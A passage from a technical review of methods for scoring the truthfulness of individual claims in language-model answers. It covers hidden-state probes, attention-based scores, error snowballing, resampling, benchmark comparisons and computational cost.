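$$\mathbf{h}_l = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{h}_{l,i}, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_{l,i})}{\sum_k \exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_{l,k})}$$

If a claim had three tokens and the products $\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_{l,i}$ were 0, 1 and 3, the tokens would get weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, whereas a plain average would give each token a third. The last token would therefore dominate, as the year should in "born in 1931".

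A linear probe then turns each layer's combined vector into a probability that the claim is true. Finally, a regression combines the probabilities from the middle third of the layers, which are layers 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B:

$$\text{INTRA} = \sum_{l} \beta_l\, q(p_l) + b$$

The function $q$ converts each probability to its position in its layer's distribution, which puts the layers on a common scale. This is necessary because a probability of 0.7 may be high at one layer and ordinary at another. Half of the training data is used to fit the probes, and the other half is used to fit the weights $\beta_l$.

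Combining layers worked at least as well as using the best single layer, which varied between datasets. The first and last layers worked poorly alone. INTRA's training claims came from one set of questions about entities, yet it had the best average AUROC of the methods without retrieval when tested on the same small models across nine datasets. Uncertainty heads were best at ranking claims from long answers but did worse on most other claims, perhaps because they normally read the whole answer.

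### Attention scores without training

Some methods use a model's internal signals without labels. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) describes RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), which relies on a few attention heads that usually attend strongly to the previous token, but less so when the model writes something false. When Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, one head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply at "falcon".

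In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $P_i$, the selected head's attention $a_i$ to the previous token, and the previous token's confidence:

$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

The score for a layer is the average of $-\log c_i$, and the final score is the highest among the chosen layers. RAUQ adds less than 1% to the computation, but it gives one score for the whole answer. A program could instead average the token values over each claim, but that method would need to be tested separately.

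### What a probe detects

A probe with a high AUROC could be responding to whether the model has learned the fact, whether it recognizes the person or thing in question, or some feature of style that tends to accompany errors, and the AUROC doesn't show which.

When a Llama probe transfers to answers by Gemma, it has no access to Gemma's hidden states, so it can't be detecting uncertainty in them. The signal must come from the text or from what Llama learned in training. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, which suggests that the probed model's knowledge matters. But the larger models also had more adapter parameters, which could explain part of the difference.

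Style is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probes' performance. The AUROCs were similar for dates, people, organizations and other types of entity, so the probes had not simply learned that some types are false more often. They could still use subtler cues, such as an unusually precise detail in a vague paragraph. Training a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels, would show how well such cues predict the labels.

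Probes might also rely on entity familiarity. Obeso and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues (2025), who found directions in hidden states that correspond to whether a model knows an entity. A probe that relied only on familiarity could have a high macro-AUROC but a poor micro-AUROC, like the scorer in the two-chemist example.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that probes can detect recall instead of truth. They asked Llama 3 8B to complete 12,293 short statements, such as a person's place of birth, and sorted the errors by how strongly each depended on the subject. They measured this by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and recording how much the predicted answer changed. They called an error "associated" if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer. For example,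 a model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Other errors were closer to guesses about unfamiliar people.

Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. Some of this gap comes from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors that resemble correct recall on one internal measure. Still, about 16% of all errors met the definition. The share was about 1% for the least popular subjects and about 30% for the most popular, where 14% of completions were associated errors and 34% were other errors. The completions were short and came from a small model, but the results suggest that probes give the least protection against errors about well-known subjects.

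### False relations between real entities

The main errors that entity probes miss are false relations between real entities, such as the claim that Ellison won a medal when she was only nominated for it. Early in training, the loss treats every word outside a labelled entity as correct, so it trains the probe to accept a wrong verb there.

The labelling instructions reduce the problem. They require an entity to be correct in its sentence as well as real, so a year attached to the wrong event counts as false. The labeller also sometimes marked a whole phrase when no single entity was wrong, such as a claim that the US Senate had never ratified an agreement because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson, who was a real senator. Most marked spans are a few tokens long, so these phrases make up a small part of the training data.

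Uncertainty heads and INTRA learn from labels for complete claims, which cover the verb as well as the names, so they can learn from claims where "won" is false. But a model that strongly associates Ellison with the medal may process the false claim that Ellison won it much as it would a remembered fact. In that case, better labels alone would not be enough to distinguish the two.

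## How earlier errors change the confidence of later claims

A language model computes each token's probability given the part of the answer it has already written. If that part contains an error, a claim that follows from the error can get a high probability even though it is probably false.

Suppose the Ellison reply continued: "She was 47 when she won the medal." Call the claim that she was born in 1931 A, and the claim about her age B. A has a probability of 0.60. If A is true, B is true with probability 0.95. If A is false, B still has a probability of 0.10, because a birth late in 1930 could also make her 47. The overall probability of B is therefore

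$$P(B) = 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

A token-probability score for B, the age, would be close to 0.95, because the prefix already gives 1931 and the model only has to subtract. The reader would see a doubtful birth year followed by an apparently certain age. If someone found that 1931 was wrong, the probability of B would drop to 0.10. A system that finds one error should therefore also lower the scores of the claims that depend on it.

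An early error can also cause new errors, which researchers call snowballing. Some of these are errors that the model would recognize in isolation.

### The 2023 experiments

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified that answer. GPT-4 was right on 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

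In one example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is actually 9685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in a new session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their errors, because every claim tested was false and a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well anyway.

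Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the wrong answers, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Making the sampling more random didn't help. Current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they are less likely to fail on yes-or-no questions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended text too, but did not test for it.

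### Editing the prefix

The SALT benchmark, whose programs compute every correct answer in advance, allows a more direct test. Amit and colleagues used its DNA task, in which each output letter depends on only one input letter, so an error in the prefix never changes what the next letter should be. They took a model's own partial answer, replaced some correct letters with random wrong ones or some wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They compared each result with the result for the unedited prefix at the same position.

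The table shows the effect on the chance that the next letter is correct. Each row holds the other row's measure constant.

| Share of correct letters in | Slope | Average effect of corrections | Average effect of corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prefix | 0.37 | +0.083 | −0.214 |
| The last ten letters | 0.19 | +0.025 | −0.164 |

A slope of 0.37 means that lowering the share of correct letters in the whole prefix by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of a correct next letter by about 3.7 points. Correctness across the whole prefix has about twice the effect of recent correctness, and corrupting the prefix reduces accuracy more than correcting it improves accuracy.

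However, the slopes are based on the share of letters that are wrong, not the number. In a prefix of 100 letters, one wrong letter is 1% of the whole but 10% of the last ten. If we take the slopes literally, a wrong letter among the last ten lowers the chance of a correct next letter by about 2.3 percentage points, and one earlier in the prefix lowers it by about 0.4.

Even with the correctness of the prefix held constant, the chance of a correct letter fell by 0.43 as the answer grew, and 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues treat prefix errors as the main cause of falling accuracy because the effect of length levels off. But the drop is large, and the experiment did not vary length at random.

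It is unclear how much of this applies to prose. Random edits differ from the errors that models make naturally. A model may also keep its place in a DNA sequence by matching its recent output to the input, which wrong letters would disrupt, but it has no such sequence to follow when writing a biography.

### Repairing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran a similar experiment on factual answers. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, and kept 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted either the correct fact or a different wrong one, and had the model continue. They also asked the model for the fact again in a separate prompt. Two annotators marked the later errors without knowing which version they were reading.

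The researchers fixed three hypotheses before scoring:

| Hypothesis | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact lowers the share of answers with a later error by at least 20 points | 92.5% fell to 48.1% | held |
| Where the correct fact removes all later errors, the model also answers correctly when asked separately | 1 of 50 | failed |
| The correct fact leads to fewer later errors than a different wrong fact | 54.6% of answers free of later errors, against 60.8% with the wrong fact | failed (p = 0.38) |

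The second and third hypotheses were tests of the idea that a model can give the right answer but gets it wrong because of its own earlier mistake. On these questions, the models lacked the knowledge, giving the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items when asked separately. This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, because SimpleQA covers obscure facts, while those results involved claims GPT-4 could easily check, such as whether 13 divides 9677.

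It is less obvious why a different wrong fact helped as much as the correct one. The continuations were about equally long, so the models did not simply write less. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may stop the model from elaborating on the original mistake, or that some later errors were invented independently and happened not to recur. The selection of answers probably contributed too. The study kept only answers that had already built on a mistake, so almost any new continuation would tend to look better. Regenerating the text after the original wrong fact, with some randomness, would show how much of the improvement comes from selection.

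In the experiment, nearly half of the continuations contained an error even when the correct fact was in place, so a system that corrects one claim in an answer still has to score the rest.

### Length and running out of facts

Later claims could also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. The researchers tested three explanations for the decline.

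The researchers first tested for error propagation, where one false claim leads to others. The correlation between one claim being false and the next being false was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further on. The researchers also changed a detail in the first sentence, such as the date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. The share of supported claims fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, over all the text after the first sentence.

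One experiment tested the effect of length itself. The model wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early or personal life, then 200 words about the person's career. Accuracy in the career section changed by no more than 0.3 points, however long the first section was.

The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split evenly between two topics. Splitting the text raised the share of supported claims by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, for example, the share rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

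For GPT-4o's biographies, running out of facts is therefore the best supported of the three explanations. But the test of propagation was mild, because a birth date that is off by a year affects little else in a life story except claims about age, like the one in the Ellison example. Such claims are too rare to affect an average over about 60 claims, although each could still have a badly inflated score. The study also covers only one model.

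In the DNA task, the input contains everything the model needs, so running out of facts can't explain the decline. Error propagation probably matters more when the parts of an answer depend closely on one another.

### Runs of false claims in larger models

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that snowballing gets stronger as models grow. The July 2026 study tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on LongFact++ prompts, and Claude labelled the claims using web search. Chakrabarti measured the relative risk, which is the rate of unsupported claims immediately after an unsupported claim divided by the rate immediately after a supported one.

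The table gives the relative risk in all answers, followed by results for mixed answers, which contain both supported and unsupported claims.

| Model size | All: relative risk | Mixed: risk after a supported claim | Mixed: risk after an unsupported claim | Mixed: relative risk | Mixed: difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
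| 4 billion | 2.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 2.85 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

The restriction to mixed answers is the only control for topic difficulty. It removes answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, but the remaining answers can still have very different error rates. Suppose that 20% of claims are false in half of the mixed answers and 60% in the other half, and that errors within an answer are independent. The risk that a claim is false is then 0.50 after a false claim and 0.33 after a true one, which gives a relative risk of 1.5 although no error has caused another. Topic difficulty could therefore explain much of the relative risk of 1.71.

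The growth with model size also depends on the measure. The smallest model's risk after a supported claim is 0.74, so its relative risk could not exceed 1.35. The difference in risk (last column) barely changes from 1.7 billion parameters up. Larger models make fewer errors after either kind of claim.

Chakrabarti repeated the test with less random sampling on 32 prompts, and the relative risk stayed above 1 at every size. Chakrabarti also tested an intervention in which a larger model monitors the smaller one as it writes. Where the larger model strongly prefers a token that the smaller one underrates, a program reduces the probability of tokens on which the two models disagree more than usual. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. However, Chakrabarti chose the best settings for each model after seeing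 the results, and the program changed probabilities many times per answer. The intervention therefore doesn't isolate the first error's effect on later claims.

### How scores and accuracy change along an answer

Chakrabarti also measured how support for claims declines with their position in an answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LongFact++, the coefficient on position in a logistic regression was −0.98. This means the odds that a claim is supported fall by a factor of $e^{0.98}$, or about 2.7, from start to end. A claim with an 80% chance of support at the start would have about a 60% chance at the end. The decline was statistically significant in 20 of 22 tests, which covered 11 models and two sets of prompts.

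Scores don't always follow this decline. In SALT, the calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. After Amit and colleagues replaced each score with the accuracy they had observed for similar scores in other answers, the error was highest at the start and fell quickly. Using the same conversion throughout an answer may make early claims look less reliable than they are.

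In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how confidence changes over the course of prose answers from seven open models. When they asked a model about its own claims, its confidence tended to be lower for later claims. Agreement between resampled answers was lowest in the middle and rose again toward the end, perhaps because many answers end with general statements that other answers also imply.

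A scorer can take position into account by including it in a regression fitted to labelled answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{1-P(\text{true})} = a + b \log\frac{s}{1-s} + c\,x$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $x$ is the claim's position. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = -0.98$, a score of 0.80 stays at 0.80 at the start of an answer and becomes 0.60 at the end. A fitted $c$ would usually be closer to zero, because the original score already reflects part of the decline.

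A claim's relative position is unknown until the answer is complete, so a system that scores claims as the model writes them would have to count the claims so far. GPT-4o's better results with two topics suggest restarting the count at each new topic. But position can only capture the general trend, so it gives neighbouring claims almost the same adjustment, even if one is true and the other false, and it lowers the scores of correct late claims.

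### Scoring a claim without the earlier text

Putting a claim into a new prompt removes the prefix, so the model can no longer work out Ellison's age from the birth year it has just written. Context added to the claim must not repeat the error, as "Mara Ellison, born in 1931, was 47 when she won the medal" would.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares P(True) with and without context. The table gives AUROCs for the claim alone, then for the claim with context.

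| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 / 0.745 | 0.698 / 0.744 | 0.793 / 0.835 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.752 / 0.775 | 0.666 / 0.753 | 0.751 / 0.798 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.755 / 0.755 | 0.747 / 0.779 | 0.801 / 0.812 |

Context helped in seven of nine comparisons, probably because it shows what the claim refers to, and made no difference in the other two. These averages cover all claims, though, and context may have a different effect on claims that depend on an earlier error. The paper also describes the context as either the passage or the original prompt, and the prompt would contain none of the model's errors. Giving the model the user's question but not its own answer is a sensible compromise.

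Sampling new answers to the user's question also avoids the original prefix. If the model writes 1931 in 60% of new answers and always mentions Ellison's age, about 61% of the answers will say 47, provided that the model's frequencies match the probabilities in the example. Resampling gives the overall probability without anyone having to work out which claims depend on which. Continuations sampled from the middle of the original answer would not give this probability, because the text before them would already contain 1931.

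One of Chakrabarti's results seems to count against fresh samples, but it may reflect the choice of measure more than a failure of resampling. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and lower entropy makes a claim look more certain. Chakrabarti sorted 25 new answers by whether they implied the claim, contradicted it or were neutral, then computed the entropy of the three shares. If no new answer mentions an invented detail, all 25 are neutral and the entropy is zero, so the claim looks certain. An entailment score would also be zero in that case, but a zero entailment score means no confidence.

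### Carrying doubt forward

Instead of removing the prefix, a scorer can pass doubt from one step to the next. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, do this with trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), which applies the formula from the Ellison example to tokens:

$$p_i = q_i\,p_{i-1} + g_i\,(1-p_{i-1})$$

The model supplies $q_i$, its probability for token $i$. The corrected probability of the previous token is $p_{i-1}$, and $g_i$ is an estimate of the chance that token $i$ is right if the previous one is wrong. With $p_{i-1} = 0.60$, $q_i = 0.95$ and $g_i = 0.10$, the corrected probability of token $i$ is again 0.61.

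The model doesn't output $g_i$, so TAD learns to predict it. During training, the model answers questions that have reference answers. The simplest version treats a token's true probability as 1 if the token appears in the reference and 0 if it doesn't, then solves the formula for $g_i$. TAD fits a linear regression to predict this value from the two probabilities and the attention between the two tokens.

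In one example, Gemma 7B was asked to name the most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States. It gave a low probability to "Spanish", the first token of its wrong answer, but high probabilities to the tokens that followed. TAD kept the probabilities of those later tokens low.

The tests used three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and nine datasets of summaries and answers. TAD had the best average rank among the methods compared, and its gains were generally larger on summaries and long answers than on short ones. It added about 0.1% to the running time, while the resampling methods added 340% to 460%.

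TAD did less well on datasets that were left out of its training data. On the scale used, 0 is no better than rejecting outputs at random and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3 8B, TAD's score fell from 0.429 to 0.256 on medical research questions and from 0.358 to 0.006 on one set of news summaries.

TAD also uses information from only the previous step. In the Ellison reply, many tokens separate "1931" from "47". A word such as "and" may fit equally well whether or not the year is right, so both $q_i$ and $g_i$ could be close to 1. The formula then gives "and" a corrected probability close to 1, and the doubt about the year is lost long before the model generates the age. The revised *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2025) adds uncertainty scores from previously generated tokens as inputs, which could reduce this problem.

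Both versions were designed to decide which whole outputs to reject, so their results don't show how well TAD would rank individual claims. IUQ, the interrogation method of Fan and colleagues, does lower confidence in claims that follow a doubtful one, but this step added little. One likely reason is that the reduction depends only on distance. After a doubtful birth year, IUQ would lower confidence in the claims about both the medal and Ellison's age, although only the age depends on the year.

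## Which signals separate true from false claims, and what they cost

Researchers have tested the four signals in different combinations and on different kinds of text, and their rankings conflict. Bouchard and colleagues compared resampling with models' stated confidence, as did *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared token probabilities, stated judgements and probes, but left out resampling because it needs the user's original prompt and their benchmark supplies only the claim. Amit and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence on SALT. Bakman and colleagues ran all four signals on the same claims, but with methods designed for short answers.

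### Resampling and the model's own judgement

The table averages the AUROCs that Bouchard and colleagues measured for five models.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Best question-based scorer | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Entailment beat stated confidence for every model on both datasets, by 0.04 to 0.17. Stated confidence was clearly better than questions on science and geography but not on biographies, where questions did better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about equally well for two other models.

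*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* gives a similar ranking for older and smaller models. The next table averages its results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on three datasets.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of new answers that support the claim | 0.815 |
| P(True), with context | 0.777 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.745 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.684 |
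| Support share, ignoring answers that omit the claim | 0.635 |

The share of supporting answers ranked first in eight of the nine settings. It outperformed stated ratings by an average of 0.13, the same margin by which entailment outperformed stated confidence on the newer models' biographies. Ignoring omissions lowered the AUROC by 0.18 (last row), which confirms that they are informative. P(True) did better than a stated rating, but it doesn't work with most leading commercial models.

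### Token probabilities, verdicts and probes

A March 2026 benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues covers 18 methods and about 52,700 claims in nine datasets. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini, scored the claims. Three of the datasets consist of template sentences such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Only two of the nine contain claims from long answers, one with about 36,400 claims that Llama 3.1 8B made about WildHallucinations subjects and the other with 921 claims by Mistral 7B.

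For the stated judgement, the model read ten worked examples, wrote a sentence or two of explanation and ended with "TRUE" or "FALSE". This is more like a short fact-check from memory than like asking the model for a numerical confidence.

The table gives average AUROCs over the three models, first for all nine datasets and then for the two with claims from long answers. Sequence probability is claim probability computed on the claim's text alone.

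| Method | Signal | All datasets | Long answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | hidden states | 0.733 | 0.669 |
| Stated verdict | model's own judgement | 0.720 | 0.671 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues' probe | hidden states | 0.720 | 0.665 |
| Sequence probability | token probabilities | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| CCP | token probabilities | 0.619 | 0.642 |

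INTRA has the best overall average, but on claims from long answers, the product of token probabilities does slightly better than any of the more elaborate methods that ran on all three models. It also beats perplexity by 0.09 on these claims. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but corrects for length, so longer claims were probably false more often. Amit and colleagues likewise found that the sum of log probabilities, which ranks items in the same order as the product, was the best ranking score on SALT. Ranking claims by word count alone would show how much of this result comes from length.

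Uncertainty heads ran only on Llama. On the WildHallucinations claims, they had the highest AUROC of the small-model methods (0.742), just ahead of the stated verdict (0.738) and INTRA (0.735). On Mistral's claims, the stated verdict had a higher AUROC than the heads (0.728 against 0.712), but the heads were much better at finding false claims, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.63 compared with 0.41. On the other seven datasets, the heads' AUROC averaged only 0.60, probably because they normally read the complete answer.

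The choice of model mattered more than the method. Vazhentsev and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check the claims from memory, and it scored 0.87 on Mistral's claims and 0.82 on the WildHallucinations claims. But this check measures GPT-4.1's knowledge rather than the confidence of the model that wrote the answer.

### Why the rankings disagree

Results conflict most clearly on whether token probabilities or stated confidence work better. On SALT, token-probability scores were significantly better than stated ones at ranking and calibration, but the stated verdict has the higher average in the 2026 benchmark. Much of that lead comes from the template datasets, where the verdict scored higher than sequence probability for every model, by 0.11 on average. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that these datasets have become too easy and that researchers have fitted their methods to them. On claims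 from long answers, the verdict did better than sequence probability for Llama but worse for Ministral and Phi-4-mini.

SALT's tasks also differ from both kinds of claim because the answers come from calculation or copying, not remembered facts. Amit and colleagues compared their ranking of confidence scores with rankings on other tests, and it agreed fairly well with the one on AIME, a mathematics competition (a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC). The ranking is therefore a better guide to mathematical work than to biographies.

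**Scoring claims in context or alone.** In the P(True) comparison above, adding context raised the average AUROC by 0.03, and the largest gain was 0.09. Context can therefore explain moderate differences between studies but not gaps of 0.20. The benchmark can't measure the full effect of leaving context out, because a filter had already removed claims that made no sense alone. The filter discarded 55% of Mistral's claims and 21% of the WildHallucinations claims, including "The album *Play* came out in 1999", which doesn't name the artist.

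CCP may depend more on context. It beat claim probability when Fadeeva and colleagues scored claims in text that the model had just written, but it trails sequence probability in the benchmark. Even on the WildHallucinations claims, which come from Llama's own answers, CCP scored 0.69 for Llama and sequence probability scored 0.70. The decomposer had rewritten those claims, so some of their words may not have been among the likely alternatives that CCP compares.

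**Models and software.** CCP's average AUROC is low mostly because of Phi-4-mini, where it scored 0.486, compared with 0.698 for Llama and 0.671 for Ministral. On Phi-4-mini's template claims about cities, CCP scored 0.435, which is worse than guessing, while sequence probability scored 0.922. A software fault seems more likely than a weakness of the method. Without Phi-4-mini, CCP averages 0.685 and sequence probability 0.700.

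Whether INTRA ranks first also depends on the model. On Phi-4-mini, two older probes averaged 0.73, ahead of INTRA's 0.695, although one of those probes reached only 0.53 on Ministral.

**Training data.** All the probes in the benchmark except the uncertainty head were trained on short claims based on PopQA. The table compares results with Llama on new PopQA claims and on claims from long answers. Sequence probability needs no training, so its decline roughly shows how much harder the claims from long answers were.

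| Method | PopQA | WildHallucinations | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.735 | 0.664 |
| SAPLMA | 0.886 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.699 |

Sequence probability fell by 0.08 on both datasets. The probes fell by 0.08 to 0.17 more than that, probably because they were trained on the wrong kind of text. This extra drop is similar to the one Obeso and colleagues saw in entity probes trained only on trivia. It largely explains why their probes trained on long answers reached 0.85 or more while SAPLMA stayed below 0.70 on long-answer claims.

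The smaller Llama's verdicts had an AUROC 0.09 higher than the average of the other two models on both the WildHallucinations claims, which Llama 3.1 70B labelled, and Mistral's claims, which GPT-4o labelled. The figures therefore show no sign that the smaller Llama did well on WildHallucinations by sharing the larger Llama's mistakes. GPT-4.1's high result on Mistral's claims is harder to judge, because GPT-4o is an earlier model from the same company and the two may make some of the same mistakes.

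### From short answers to long ones

Bakman and colleagues adapted short-answer methods to claims, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The methods were less accurate on long answers than on short ones, and they did worse on a broad set of topics than on biographies.

Such a drop can be uneven, as in the probe study by Obeso and colleagues. These are its AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, scored on the answer itself for TriviaQA and on the entities in long answers for LongFact.

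| Method | TriviaQA | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia but scored 0.11 lower on long answers. The probe's training data included both kinds of text, and the trivia test was fairly easy. Someone who chose a method from the trivia results alone would pick token entropy, even though its lead over guessing shrinks by almost half on long answers.

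Prompts can also affect some signals more than others. When Bakman and colleagues instructed models to answer confidently, methods based on token probabilities became noticeably less accurate for GPT-4o mini. Methods based on agreement between answers lost less accuracy. Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most methods. These tests used short answers, but many developers ask for a confident tone in their system prompts, so they should test a scorer with the prompt they plan to use.

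### What reasoning does to the signals

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same size and architecture, one of which had been trained to reason before answering. They also prompted ordinary models to work step by step. Across these comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and lowered the AUROC by 23.3% in relative terms. An accuracy of 40% would become 71%, and an AUROC of 0.70 would become 0.54, barely better than guessing. Step-by-step prompting had a small effect, and training for reasoning had a much larger one.

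Reasoning also reduced the calibration error by 60.8%, but it had no significant effect on calibration once the researchers accounted for the higher accuracy (p = 0.567). A model that gives high scores to everything becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

A likely cause of the weaker ranking is that the model settles its doubts while reasoning, and SALT scores only the final answer.

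Results from Bouchard and colleagues fit this explanation. The correlation between a biography's average token log probability and its share of true claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini 2.5 models, which reason by default. Entailment between resampled answers still had correlations of 0.73 and 0.69 for the Gemini models. Resampling repeats the reasoning as well as the answer, so an uncertain birth year can change from one answer to the next. The Gemini and GPT models differ in many other ways, though, and SALT did not test resampling. For models that reason, the evidence favours resampling over token probabilities, but confirming this would require testing both on the same prose.

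### Combining signals

Combining two signals helps most when they make different mistakes. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that combining agreement between answers with the model's own judgement improves calibration, while combining two scores of the same type adds little. Scores of the same type tend to agree, so the second provides little new information.

In the five resampled answers about Mara Ellison, the true medal claim and the false birth year both had an agreement score of 0.4. If P(True) is 0.80 for the medal and 0.60 for the birth year, averaging the two scores for each claim gives 0.60 and 0.50, which correctly ranks the medal claim higher.

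The paper also proposes two ways to lower the score when the signals disagree. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two scores, $\alpha$ the weight on $A$, and $C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$ their weighted average. The first method, AdjustedAlpha, changes the weight to $\alpha + \gamma(B-A)$. Substituting this into the average gives

$$C' = C - \gamma\,(B-A)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the medal's score falls from 0.60 to 0.584 and the birth year's from 0.50 to 0.496. The second method, DampedFusion, multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the disagreement:

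$$C' = C\,\bigl(1 - k\,|B-A|\bigr)$$

With $k = 0.02$, this lowers the score by at most 2%. In the paper's tests, both methods outperformed earlier ways of combining scores. But with constants this small, they can reorder only claims whose averages are already close, so an ordinary weighted average is a reasonable place to start.

Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 of their methods, using 100 labelled examples to put the scores on a common scale. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. The questions came from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

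| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of normalized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A linear model that learned how much weight to give each method matched or beat the best single method in all four tests. Simple averaging did well on trivia but poorly on mathematics with Llama, probably because it gave weak methods as much weight as strong ones. The gains were at most 0.06 and apply to short answers. Running 19 methods on every claim would also take a lot of computation. For long answers, adding one stated confidence score per claim to an existing resampling score would take less computation and could be tested instead.

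### The cost of scoring 25 claims

Bouchard and colleagues measure work by counting generations, which are extra calls to a language model, and comparisons, which a much smaller entailment model can do. $N$ is the number of claims in the answer and $m$ is the number of new answers. For question-based scoring, $Q$ is the number of questions per claim and $r$ is the number of resampled answers to each question. The table gives the totals for $N = 25$, $m = 10$, $Q = 1$ and $r = 5$.

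| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons | Total for 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | $m + 1$ | $mN$ | 11 generations, 250 comparisons |
| Graph scoring | $3m + 1$ | about $3mN$ | 31 generations, 750 comparisons |
| Questions | $N(Q(1+r)+1) + 1$ | $rQN$ | 176 generations, 125 comparisons |

Entailment scoring takes ten calls to generate new answers and one to split the original answer into claims. Graph scoring also splits each new answer and merges its claims into a common list, for a total of three calls per new answer. The merged list is about three times as long as the original, so graph scoring requires about three times as many comparisons. Question-based scoring takes seven calls per claim (one to write the question, one for a first answer and five for resampled answers), plus one call to split the original answer. Using five new answers instead of ten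 reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests, and it lowers the total for entailment to 6 generations and 125 comparisons.

If a large language model makes each comparison in a separate call, the totals become 261 calls for entailment and 781 for graph scoring.

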